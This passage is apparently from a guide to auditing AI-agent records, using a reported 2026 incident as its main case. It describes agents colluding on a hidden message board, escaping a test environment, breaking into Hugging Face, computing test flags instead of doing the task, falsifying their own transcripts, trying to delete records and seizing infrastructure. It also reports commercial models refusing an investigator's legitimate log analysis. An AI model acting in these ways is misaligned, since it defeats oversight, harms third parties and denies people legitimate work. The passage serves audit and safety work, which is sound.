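
The best-documented review of this kind concerns a much larger set of records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used.

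A complete log is of little use unless someone compares it with other records. OpenAI had the fullest logs of the intrusion at Hugging Face but was slow to discover that its own agents were behind it. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

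The transcripts also contained facts that the test scores would have hidden. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program and prove it by submitting a secret string called a flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for this, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent that submitted a computed flag would have received full marks for a skill it hadn't used. A low score could also mislead, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. An agency that measures only how many of its agent's decisions are correct has the same problem, since an agent that never opens the payslips will still be right some of the time.

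### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

Wijk and colleagues worked from two sets of records supplied by OpenAI. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a collection of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript in the collection. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

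OpenAI responded by inviting the researchers back for a third visit and giving them 1,196 transcripts. This time it had selected every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. Together, the two collections contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

The researchers then drew another 100 messages. An AI system searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written each message and found it for 93. For another six, it found the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript stopped too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's machine was reset. It couldn't find the writer of the remaining one. (The report's table lists seven messages in the middle group, which adds up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

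They concluded from this that the agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board. These are reasonable best estimates, but a sample of 100 leaves some room for error. One message in the sample was untraced, so agents outside the collection could have written nearly 5% of all messages. Seven actions were missing, so the transcripts could have captured as little as 87% of the activity.

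That test worked back from effects to records. The transcripts also showed agents exchanging messages in places the copy of the board didn't cover, including outside services, so the board was an incomplete record too, although the researchers believe only a small minority of the communication took place elsewhere.

Records were preserved late, which left gaps that tracing couldn't fill. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July while dealing with an earlier security problem, and this erased all the messages on a previous board. It copied the main board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The researchers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think it unlikely that anyone materially changed the board. They can't rule it out, though, because they had no transcripts from the final days. Daily fingerprints held by an outside witness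 would have exposed any later change to the messages they covered.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. Without those, the researchers couldn't have told which agent made a discovery and which copied it.

They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times of the steps in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, the method places step 120 at 10:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long, which is often wrong.

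To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and these agreed with the reconstruction to within a few minutes. The large test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together and the method is least reliable where they are scarce.

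An error of a few minutes matters little for an attack that lasted days. But in the benefits case, the storage service delivered the payslips six seconds before the refusal. A reconstruction like this one couldn't show which came first, so the agency needs a recorder that timestamps every step.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

On the third visit, the researchers discovered that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7% of the total. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer they imagined would read the transcripts. The researchers found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but a human investigator reading the same transcripts could still be misled.

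All the alterations the researchers found were small tests, easy to recognise once someone looked. They searched for subtler or more extensive ones and found none, though they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no trace. They think they would have seen some intermediate cases if the agents had progressed to tampering of that kind. This argument is sensible but weaker for the days after 13 July, when the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems, because the researchers weren't allowed to investigate that period.

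By then the researchers had spent two visits on the smaller collection of 285 transcripts, and their search for deceptive behaviour hadn't found the alterations. If 7% of these transcripts were also affected, the search had missed about 20 altered records. The collection was more than large enough according to the sampling arithmetic, but that arithmetic assumes that a check will recognise an alteration, and this assumption had failed.

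A reviewer should therefore rank the reliability of an agent's transcript by how much the agent could tamper with it, even if the operator's software wrote it. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### AI analysts that believed what they read

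Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The analysts ran twelve searches over the whole collection, each for a different kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its reports contained serious errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, and the researchers accepted between three and six of them.

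The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The analyst that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Wijk said the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous".

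The researchers didn't notice any analyst lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if one had. They checked samples by hand where they could, but say that they often had to defer to the analysts and that they understand this incident less well than a simpler one that people could have investigated themselves.

A reviewer who has to use AI for reading can reduce the risk by choosing a model from a different developer than the one under review, planting known alterations to measure how many it catches, and requiring it to cite the exact passage behind each claim. She should also read some randomly chosen passages that the AI didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones won't show what it missed.

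### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. The questions didn't cover why the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

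OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had over a hundred direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the report to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased others. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

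The researchers relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. The tracing test gives this some support, because a missing transcript would have left messages on the board that couldn't be traced to a writer. The test can't detect a deletion that OpenAI made in both the transcripts and the board.

Critics focused on the investigation's scope. In the New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considered the agents' later takeover of much of OpenAI's own infrastructure more revealing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, pointed out that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property but still let outsiders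 examine their systems.

The researchers conceded much of this in their report. They wrote that their work depends on good relations with AI companies, that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that these concerns affected their judgment during editing. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Cotra told the New York Times that their view of the incident had changed in big ways over the six days.

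That last remark supports the critics as much as OpenAI. If the researchers had left after the two days first planned, they wouldn't have known that they had only a minority of the transcripts or that agents had altered some of them. Their findings about the week of the attack are well supported, but a reader shouldn't extend them to the whole incident. OpenAI's technical report covers the longer period, but the researchers didn't see it before publication or check its claims.

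The same dispute returned in November, when OpenAI announced longer assessments by four outside organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can decide which staff some assessors speak to, although its chief executive had promised access like an employee's. One new term is an improvement, however. Under the agreement with Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

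### What two separate accounts support

Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from its own side before the researchers arrived at OpenAI. Its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), explains that the company used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

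Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 27 July 2026. The report's summary, which Schneier reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and it matched these to its own platform's logs.

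These actions can't be matched one for one with the 70,000 messages on OpenAI's side, because a message isn't an action, but the two accounts can still be compared on particular facts.

| Fact | Evidence held by OpenAI | Evidence held by Hugging Face | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack was most intense on 11 July | Messages and transcripts | Number of actions per day | Two independent sources |
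| The agents lost access on 13 July | Transcripts in which their credentials stop working | Its own record of shutting them out | Two independent sources |
| A malicious dataset let them in | Messages and transcripts | Platform logs | Two sources, though Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from Hugging Face |
| How they escaped from the test environment | OpenAI's investigation | A summary of OpenAI's account | One source |
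| Which models were responsible | Transcripts and company statements | Nothing when it first disclosed the attack | One source |
| Why they attacked | The agents' written reasoning | An inference from what they took | The accounts differ |

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already compute the flags. The second explanation is better supported because it draws on the reasoning of many agents and fits what they did before the attack. But the agents' written reasoning is their own account, and much of it was selected by an AI that accepted claims too readily.

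The dates appear to conflict too. The timeline in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* puts the agents' initial access on 9 July, but the researchers say the first break-in to Hugging Face's servers was on 11 July. Hugging Face probably starts from 9 July because the agents took over the outside machine that day. A reviewer who finds such a difference should check what each party was counting before suspecting either of an error.

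A third record, described in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, is a threat-monitoring service's catalogue of 544 files in two public repositories where the agents had stored material. The last upload was at 01:38 on 12 July. In the researchers' reconstruction, which used different records, a large share of the agents stopped at around 01:30. The close match is good evidence that the reconstructed times are roughly right for that night, although none of the records shows why the agents stopped.

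### Writing up the findings

The reviewer of the benefits case has far fewer records and can compare them more exactly. The agent told the caseworker that it had read the payslips. Suppose the storage service's log shows that the service delivered three payslips, but the agency's record of the model's input contains only two.

She could report that the service sent all three files, citing the service's log, which the agency can't edit. She could add that the model received only two of them. The evidence for this is the agency's own record, but that record harms the agency's case, and a party seldom falsifies evidence against itself. She could put the agent's statement last, as a claim that the input record contradicts.

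If she learned something only from a conversation with the agency's staff, she should say so. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a useful rule for such information. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal company statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

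The reviewer still doesn't know why the third payslip went missing. The software that passes files to the model may have cut it off, in which case the same fault could affect other claimants. She should ask the agency to compare the number of files delivered with the number in the model's input for every refusal since the software last changed. A program can check them all in minutes, so she doesn't need to rely on a sample.
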